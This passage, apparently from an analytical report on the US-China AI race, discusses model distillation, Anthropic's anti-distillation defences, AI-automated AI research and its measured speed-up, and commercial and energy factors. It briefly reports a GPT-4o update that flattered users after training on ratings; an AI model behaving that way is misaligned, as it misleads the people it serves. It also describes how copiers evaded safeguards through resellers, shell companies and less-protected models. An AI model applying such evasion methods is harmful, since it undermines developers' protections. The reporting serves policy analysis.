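In its September report, Anthropic says its own experiments found a "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures. In January 2025, Amodei described DeepSeek's flagship model as in line with the expected fall in costs. A year later, his company wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. The two statements are compatible, since the second also covers later models, but neither included an estimate of how many months developers gained by copying.

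DeepSeek directly compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On a difficult mathematics exam, the first copy scored 47 per cent, the second 72.6 per cent, and R1 79.8 per cent. Distillation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the first copy's score and R1's, with far fewer examples than Anthropic says DeepSeek took from Claude in two weeks of July 2026. But the distilled model was about a twentieth of R1's size, and DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning. A large model that is already close to the frontier probably gains less, especially if it is trained only on summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

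Chinese developers lag by less than the chip shortage would predict, and the difference gives a rough upper limit on what distillation contributes. That difference is about six or seven months, or three to five if the longer lags on private benchmarks are more accurate. It includes everything that helps Chinese developers make up for the shortage, so distillation's own share is probably smaller.

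The dates don't fit the view that distillation was the core of China's progress from the start. The agencies trace the organised campaigns to late 2024, but DeepSeek was already within about 3 ECI points of the best American model in May 2024. In a chart based on Epoch AI's data, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the gap at roughly 3 points in January 2025 and 9 in November, so it grew while the alleged campaigns were under way. American progress had sped up by then, and the gap might have grown more without copying. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against distillation, acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate China's own progress from what it copied.

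Sokhansanj doubts that distillation matters much to the strongest models. He notes that DeepSeek was among China's best developers although Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges from it, against 13 million from MiniMax. Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek, in a campaign that came after V4 Pro's release in April. The later count therefore weakens his argument about future models, but not about V4 Pro. Still, DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models, since the American agencies say that it also used GPT, Gemini and Grok.

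The speed of copying also suggests that its value is limited. The Information reported in late October that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's update came out on 17 October. The report relies on anonymous sources, and no published records confirm it. But if developers can train a new model on a teacher's answers within six weeks and still remain six months behind, much of the teacher's ability isn't passed on through its answers.

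### Whether a copier can overtake its source

People who think distillation can't threaten the American lead often argue that a copy is never better than the original. This is true if a student only imitates one teacher's typical answers, because the loss in the formula above is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, mistakes included.

Developers can get more from distillation by choosing which answers to copy. If a teacher model solves a problem half the time and the developer asks four times, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one answer is right. A student model trained only on the right answers may learn to solve on its first attempt problems that the teacher solves only some of the time. Developers can also combine teachers. The agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, and a student could learn programming from one and mathematics from another.

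Reinforcement learning after distillation can in principle remove the ceiling set by the teacher, because the reward depends on whether the program runs or the proof is correct. In early 2025 researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to further train a very small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 28.8 to 43.1 per cent, slightly above OpenAI's much larger o1-preview but still far below R1. A student can therefore improve on what it copied, but it would need a lot of its own compute to pass a strong teacher.

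The Russian report *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026) includes Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one programming test, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. A win on a single test would be unsurprising, but the best Chinese models remain clearly behind across many tests. In practice, a company that distills a competitor's model is limited mostly by time and chips. It can't learn from the model until it has access, and while it trains, the leader is already using more chips to build the next one.

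### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced hacking. The British and American testers switched the filters off when they measured the American models, so they were measuring a skill that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

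Z.ai's behaviour fits this explanation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought were less protected. CAISI later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But Z.ai had also built its own practice challenges from public lists of software flaws, and these may have helped as much as the American models' answers.

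Other research from Anthropic points the opposite way. It found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If that effect were strong, Kimi K3 should have gained more hacking ability from Claude's programming answers than it did. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a small experiment in which not everything carried over. CTGT, a company that builds distilled models, trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the new model didn't share DeepSeek's censorship of politically sensitive subjects. Censorship is a behavior rather than a skill, though, so the experiment is only limited evidence about whether skills such as hacking carry over.

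Kimi K3's uneven abilities may have nothing to do with its teacher models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was just as uneven in April, strong in mathematics and weak in hacking. Writing an exploit is a long task in which one mistake ruins the result, and weaker models fall furthest behind on such tasks. Training for it requires many simulated computers and a lot of compute, which Chinese developers lack. Moonshot may also have prioritized programming and office work, which customers pay for. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model and looks weak only in comparison with American models.

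The filters probably contributed, but a general shortage of compute would produce a similar pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two copies of the same model on equal numbers of answers from a teacher model, with the hacking answers removed from one set. If the copies did about equally well at exploits, the filters would explain little of the pattern.

### Defences and their side effects

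American companies have tried to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 Anthropic has stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic can also require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

Anthropic first tried altering answers secretly in June, when it launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that changed the responses to some requests. Customers couldn't tell whether they were getting the model's best answers. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the target as suspected distillation, while Anthropic spoke more broadly of work on frontier language models. The company soon apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and made the safeguards visible. Three months later, the American agencies recommended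 that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objected that anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

The strongest measures came in October, when Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts and added a two-stage filter to catch attempts to extract it. It also began to charge repeat offenders for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company says that copiers now extract 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning and that the filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use. It also says it has turned away significant revenue.

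A fall of that size might still leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 per cent, 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined. A fall of 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million, more than the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so a copier that hid its activity better would make the defences appear more successful than they were.

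Some of the copying has probably moved elsewhere. The restrictions on Claude pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser, according to sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Z.ai had already done something similar with hacking. Developers can also get round the defences by buying saved conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from dealers, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Defences therefore work much better if all the leading companies adopt them, and the White House wants to help these companies share information about copiers.

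There are some signs that defences against distillation are having an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek, and people who spoke to Reuters partly blamed the defences for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes a measurement of the effect.

### What a longer lag would prove

If distillation accounts for much of China's ability to catch up, the lag should grow in 2027. But Anthropic announced its new defences on 12 October, and the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so both will affect any flagship model that Chinese developers train over the winter. A longer lag would suggest that the measures worked together or that American companies had sped up, but it wouldn't by itself show that Chinese developers had depended on copying.

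Comparing skills may separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing reasoning traces better than comparing companies would. A chip shortage should hold back almost every skill, while losing the traces should most damage the skills that developers copied most, such as long programming tasks. Comparing companies is harder because Alibaba and Moonshot, which rely most on data centres abroad, also had the largest recent distillation counts in Anthropic's figures. If they fall behind DeepSeek, either cause could be responsible.

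Claude Mythos Preview is a different kind of test, because the public can't use it and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it. If Chinese developers match its hacking ability about as quickly as they matched earlier American models, that would show that they could keep up without copying the leading model, though they might still have learned from other models. If they take much longer, their lack of access to Mythos and their shortage of chips would explain the delay equally well.

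## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

The company that builds a model can use it to develop the next one as soon as training ends, before any rival can copy it. If better models speed up research, the leader has a head start that rivals can't fully erase by copying. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. No comparable public estimate exists for a Chinese company, so it is unclear how much of that speedup is an advantage over China.

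### When the loop sustains itself

The strongest form of the compounding claim is that a better model finds better training methods, those methods produce the next model sooner, and that model finds still more methods. The leader could then develop several generations of models while the follower develops one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies with nearly equal technical skill could end up with very unequal capabilities in this way.

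Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when AI does the research, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The speedup sustains itself only if software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, more than doubles each time the total research done by humans and AI doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of research effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the next three doublings of efficiency take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If it yields exactly one, every doubling takes 12 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

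*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, concluded from past data that the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty if AI automated AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also published by Forethought, argues that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. In the example with ever-shorter doublings, an infinite number of them would fit into about three and a half years. That could happen only if the time needed to design, train and deploy a model shrank almost to zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that, which would be enough to leave a follower far behind.

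### Experiments still need chips

AI Futures Project models an extreme case in which AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger and every AI researcher is as productive as the best human ones. In this model, progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the number of chips doesn't grow as much as the workforce and researchers have to wait to test their ideas.

Even so, a developer moving 25 times faster would make about two years of progress in a month. The shortage of chips slows the loop a great deal but doesn't make it harmless, and the shortage favours whichever country has more chips. The 25-fold figure comes from a model, and the evidence behind such models is weak. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its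 research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly.

A new method may also help a developer more if it has more chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 times for small ones. A follower that copied a method for a smaller training run would then gain less from it. The difference between the two countries is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 is also large, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

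AI could also speed up one part of AI research but not the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. AI is good at improving kernels because a computer can quickly check the result, whereas testing a new design for a whole model is slower and more expensive. But the gains from better kernels are limited. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, even a perfect one is only twice as fast. Progress may therefore speed up for a while and then stall on whatever AI can't yet improve, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

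### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with humans on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

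Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks but none of them had been delaying the rest, the next model would arrive no sooner.

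Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people still had to review the code, and review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and AI makes that instant, the engineer's work overall is at most twice as fast.

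Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if the rest of the work were a strict limit, faster coding could raise the amount of code only by a limited amount. Given the eightfold increase, the limit is probably looser than the simple calculation assumes, unless much of the extra code is of little use. Not all of his colleagues agree with his assumptions.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI hopes to have a system that can do research on its own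 by March 2028.

### What outsiders have measured

Cunningham and colleagues used public data to check the condition for a self-sustaining loop. Each year, algorithms had become about three times as efficient, while the staff and chips that companies used for research had also roughly tripled. Each doubling of effort therefore gave about one doubling of efficiency, which is the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

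That would be enough to keep the loop going at a steady pace if AI did all the research. Since it doesn't, the paper examines how much a better model adds to research effort. Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, so a gain of that size has to roughly double research effort to sustain that pace, which means 15 per cent more effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The paper puts the true figure below even 9 per cent, partly because research needs more than people. It concludes that the loop wasn't sustaining itself but was getting stronger. In an informal July note for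 METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the estimate "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the paper's condition if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But these were informal Slack polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report and for overlooking the possibility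 that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's November report is better evidence. Its researchers spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic staff and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain. If METR is right, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

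The report made several earlier judgements out of date. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

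Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of the analysis. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put the true speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, so it could be fairly modest. Globaia adds that the estimate is subjective and covers only one company. Until November, nearly all the public evidence had come from the companies themselves, through what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

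Even if Anthropic's speed did double, AI agents may have raised its pace once, to a new lasting level, without starting a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that fast progress is possible without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. A clear test would be whether progress kept accelerating after a company stopped adding staff and chips, but the leading companies are still adding both. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the assessment.

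### Models that only their makers can use

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version. Private use now seems to last longer. METR identified three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August or September, and September or October. Anthropic had already had the oldest for more than three months when METR published its report on 5 November.

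A company can keep using a model for research while holding back its release for safety testing. The delay therefore doesn't slow the use of AI to build better AI unless the company also restricts what its own staff do with the model.

Anthropic has also withheld details of how it achieved the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If he is right, other companies could copy at least some of Anthropic's methods, and its advantage will last only as long as those methods stay secret. AI Futures Project expects such secrets to leak.

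### How much of the speed-up China can share

AI research by AI feeds a compounding lead only if it speeds up American companies more than Chinese ones.

Public evidence about automated research in Chinese companies is thin. The closest available evidence is the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write kernels, where scaling01 puts it level with Claude Fable 5 at the frontier. Faster kernels reduce the chip time each experiment needs, which matters a lot to a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot very likely uses the model for this, but kernels alone probably won't produce a long acceleration because such improvements soon run out. Skill at writing kernels is also weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 can choose experiments or interpret their results.

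Chinese researchers can also use American models through resellers, to write code and check ideas as well as to collect answers for distillation. Suppose each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research effort, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. If a Chinese company used only its own models and these were 7 points behind, an American company would get about 1.8 times as much research effort from the same staff and chips. If the Chinese company instead used an American model three months older than the American company's internal one, the gap would be about 3.5 points at the usual pace of progress, and the American company would get about 1.35 times as much.

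Access to American models could therefore remove more than half of this advantage, but in practice it would probably remove less. Anthropic blocks Chinese users when it identifies them, and a company that gives Claude its unreleased code shows its plans to a competitor. Large-scale automation also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A Chinese company that ran thousands of its own agents would have fewer chips left for experiments. American models would run on someone else's chips, but thousands of agents would be hard to hide from the seller.

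The loop probably favours the United States for now, because American companies get better models first and have more chips to run them on. The size of this advantage is uncertain. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and in scaling01's comparison OpenAI's released models were improving only slightly faster than Moonshot's. If Anthropic does not share its speed-up, the American lead could grow even though most American companies are no faster than Chinese ones.

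### Why early compounding is hard to see

Suppose China is six months behind when AI begins to speed up research, and that for the next two years the American leader moves at 1.5 times the normal speed and the Chinese follower at 1.2 times. The leader gains 0.3 months of normal progress on the follower every month, so after a year the gap has grown from 6 months of normal progress to 9.6. But at its new speed the leader covers 9.6 months of normal progress in 6.4 calendar months (9.6 ÷ 1.5), so the follower's lag in calendar time has hardly changed.

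| Months since the speed-up began | Gap in months of normal progress | Gap in ECI points | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 8.8 |

The lag falls for the first five months, because the follower is moving at 1.2 times normal speed through levels that the leader passed at normal speed. Anyone tracking only the lag would conclude that China was catching up. After ten months the lag is back to six months, and it doesn't pass eight months until the second year.

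The gap in points gives an earlier warning, but after a year it has grown by only 4.2 points, and individual scores have errors of several points. The forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower would need at its own speed to reach the leader's present level, would also reveal more. It would be eight months after a year, but it can only be forecast.

If the leader moves faster and both countries' speeds stay constant, the lead grows by the same amount every month. This isn't compounding, but in the first year it would look almost the same as compounding.

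Both measures are less reliable when companies use models internally without releasing them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The broader acceleration appears only when METR adds the unreleased models. If American companies speed up internally but release models at the old pace, comparisons of public models will show a steady lead and then a sudden jump when the companies release their newer models. Chinese companies could hide an acceleration in the same way.

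## Whether money, electricity and researchers favour the leader

A lead could compound through the market as well as through research if better models bring in more money and that money buys chips for still better models. Companies also need chips to run the AI agents that help build their next models. In November 2026 Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record. The offering and an accompanying private share sale were expected to raise about $105 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and the company plans to spend part of that on computing.

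### From sales to chips

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* puts the company's largest cost, computing, at nearly $9 billion for the first half and about $5 billion for the third quarter, together about 42 per cent of revenue over the nine months.

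Sales seem to follow the quality of the newest model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic says each new Claude has increased its sales. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue last quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That percentage is only limited evidence of this, since many customers would have moved to the newest model anyway. A company whose income depends on its latest model can also lose that income quickly, though the money stays in the United States if a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic.

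Revenue covers only a small part of what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, about six years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 years of revenue at its present pace. Investors have to cover much of the difference until sales catch up, and some are also suppliers. Google and Nvidia, which sell Anthropic computing power or chips, each agreed to buy $10 billion of its shares.

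The loop can therefore also hurt a leader. Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not its models stay ahead, so a year of weak sales could leave it paying for chips it can't afford. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a bet on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

### What Chinese developers earn

The figures below either cover only part of a year or project annual sales from recent business, and are best treated as unaudited. OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from one unnamed person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The Chinese figures come from the companies, as reported in Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* and Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde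 400 arttı*.

| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion (July–September) | Over $65 billion (end of July) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (July–September) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Z.ai | $142 million (January–June) | $1.6 billion (end of August) |
| MiniMax | $117 million (January–June) | $800 million (end of August) |

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than it appears. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

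The gap between Anthropic's revenue and Z.ai's is far larger than any accounting difference. Z.ai's revenue was a little over $100 million in 2025. Anthropic's was about 40 times Z.ai's in the first half of that year and about 115 times in the first half of 2026. That rise is consistent with a compounding commercial lead, but by late summer the ratio between their annualised revenues was back to about 40. Part of the fall may be due to the switch from reported to annualised revenue, which aren't strictly comparable, but the ratio clearly hasn't settled into steady growth.

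80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Z.ai and MiniMax account for only about 2 per cent, so most of that tenth must come from larger companies. These rarely publish separate figures for AI. Alibaba's whole cloud business was bringing in $22 billion a year in autumn 2025, and Ostrovsky treats that as an upper limit on what its models earned.

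Investment is similarly uneven. According to Chan's figures from the spring, the four biggest American spenders planned to invest an average of roughly nine times as much as Alibaba in 2026. If the money buys chips, it widens the lead. But a fixed advantage in chips produces a fixed lag ("How a chip advantage becomes a model advantage"), so for the loop to keep widening the lead, American companies would have to outspend Chinese ones by a larger multiple every year.

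### Cheap models and falling prices

A better model earns extra money only while customers will pay extra for it. Morningstar, an investment research company cited by TechCentral.ie, calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Part of that fall reflects lower costs, so it isn't all lost profit. Open-weight models also push prices down, because a cloud company can offer one without paying to train it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 per cent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September.

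On Vercel, a developer platform that passes requests to many different models, open models processed 13 per cent of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending, so its average price must have been at least nearly double everyone else's. Many customers evidently think the better model is worth the higher price. Vercel's users can switch models more easily than most companies can, so open models' share has probably grown less elsewhere.

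Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing as it has. That would protect the industry's income, but not necessarily the leader's share of it. Price competition hurts the followers too. Z.ai kept 50 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of its services in the first half of 2025 but only 26 per cent a year later, partly because it had moved into less profitable cloud services. Lower prices don't by themselves improve Chinese models; they mainly weaken the feedback that would make a lead compound, because the leader earns less from each month it is ahead.

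### Investors and states that fund followers

A company can attract capital without being ahead. Z.ai, which trails Anthropic, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By the end of August its shares had fallen about 60 per cent from their June record, but the company was still worth more than nine times as much as at its listing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续*. At its peak of $137 billion, Z.ai was worth around 200 times the revenue analysts expected for the year, while Anthropic's offering valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue.

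That capital lets Z.ai spend more than twice its revenue on research and development. Other Chinese developers depend less on investors. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI from their shopping and advertising businesses, and the hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek's early research. The state can also pay, although it is unclear how much of its new venture fund will go to language models. None of this money depends on the size of the gap, so it is neither feedback nor catch-up. It lowers the growth difference in the equation from "When a lead grows, holds or closes" by letting followers do more of their own work.

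Export controls limit the chips that Chinese AI companies can buy, however much money they have. Z.ai says that a shortage of computing power is holding back its growth and making its service worse at busy times, according to Ekonomim. A Chinese company with another billion dollars may have to rent chips at a high price or wait for Huawei to make more. So the commercial loop favours American companies partly because Washington has stopped Chinese companies from readily turning money into computing power.

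### What companies learn from their users

Users could also help a leader by providing training data. When a programmer rejects a model's suggestion or reports that its code failed, the model's developer can train on that feedback. A company with more customers collects more feedback, which could improve its model and attract still more customers.

There is evidence that such data change a model, though not always for the better. In April 2025 OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o. People had rewarded answers they liked, which weren't always good ones, and the model began to flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days.

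The number of users is also a poor guide to which company has the best model. Z.ai built the leading Chinese model of June 2026, though its model platform had only 7.4 million registered users in August and ByteDance's chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI hasn't stayed in first place despite ChatGPT's enormous audience. Usage data may matter more for long programming tasks, but companies don't publish the experiments that would test this.

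Chinese developers give up some of this data by publishing their weights. When an American business runs Kimi on a service such as Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, Moonshot doesn't normally see the conversation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's interface for developers handled in March. Usage data therefore probably adds a little to American feedback, but much less than chips or automated research do.

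### Electricity

China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive. China's National Energy Administration reported that generating capacity grew by about 430 gigawatts in 2024, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 49 gigawatts of new large-scale capacity. Most of the new capacity in both countries was solar, wind or batteries, which can't by themselves run a data centre day and night.

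China currently has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American export rules could have let China buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice what Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips would need about 1.25 gigawatts in total, or 0.3 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

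Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and runs constantly for four years at 1.4 kilowatts. Halving the price of power from 8 to 4 cents a kilowatt-hour would save about $2,000, or 7 per cent of the chip's price. A developer would gain far more from being allowed to buy a better chip.

Electricity would matter more if chips became plentiful. Suppose each country could get enough chips in a year to use 20 gigawatts, but American companies could connect only 15 gigawatts to the grid. A quarter of the new American chips would sit idle, while China could run all of its own. Abundant power would also let China use large numbers of less efficient Huawei chips. So China's electricity advantage becomes important at roughly the same time as its chip industry does, perhaps in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls is weak.

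Electricity could eventually speed up China's own progress, but it doesn't make a lead compound, because a better model doesn't produce more power. Nor does it help a follower catch up by copying, since a follower can't copy a rival's power stations. American companies know that power could limit them and have been signing contracts with energy suppliers, including the owners of nuclear plants.

### Researchers and the methods they carry

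More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many then moved to the United States, where American companies could offer them more chips and higher pay. Anthropic's policy paper argues that talented people go where the best models are. If so, they help the leader extend its lead. But Ostrovsky reports an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. The data end before the present race began, and they count published authors, so they may miss people at companies that keep their best work secret.

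DeepSeek has shown that a follower needs few people with foreign experience. A Stanford analysis cited by Ostrovsky found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. They could develop their own methods, or learn foreign ones from published papers and code and from a few colleagues who had returned from abroad.

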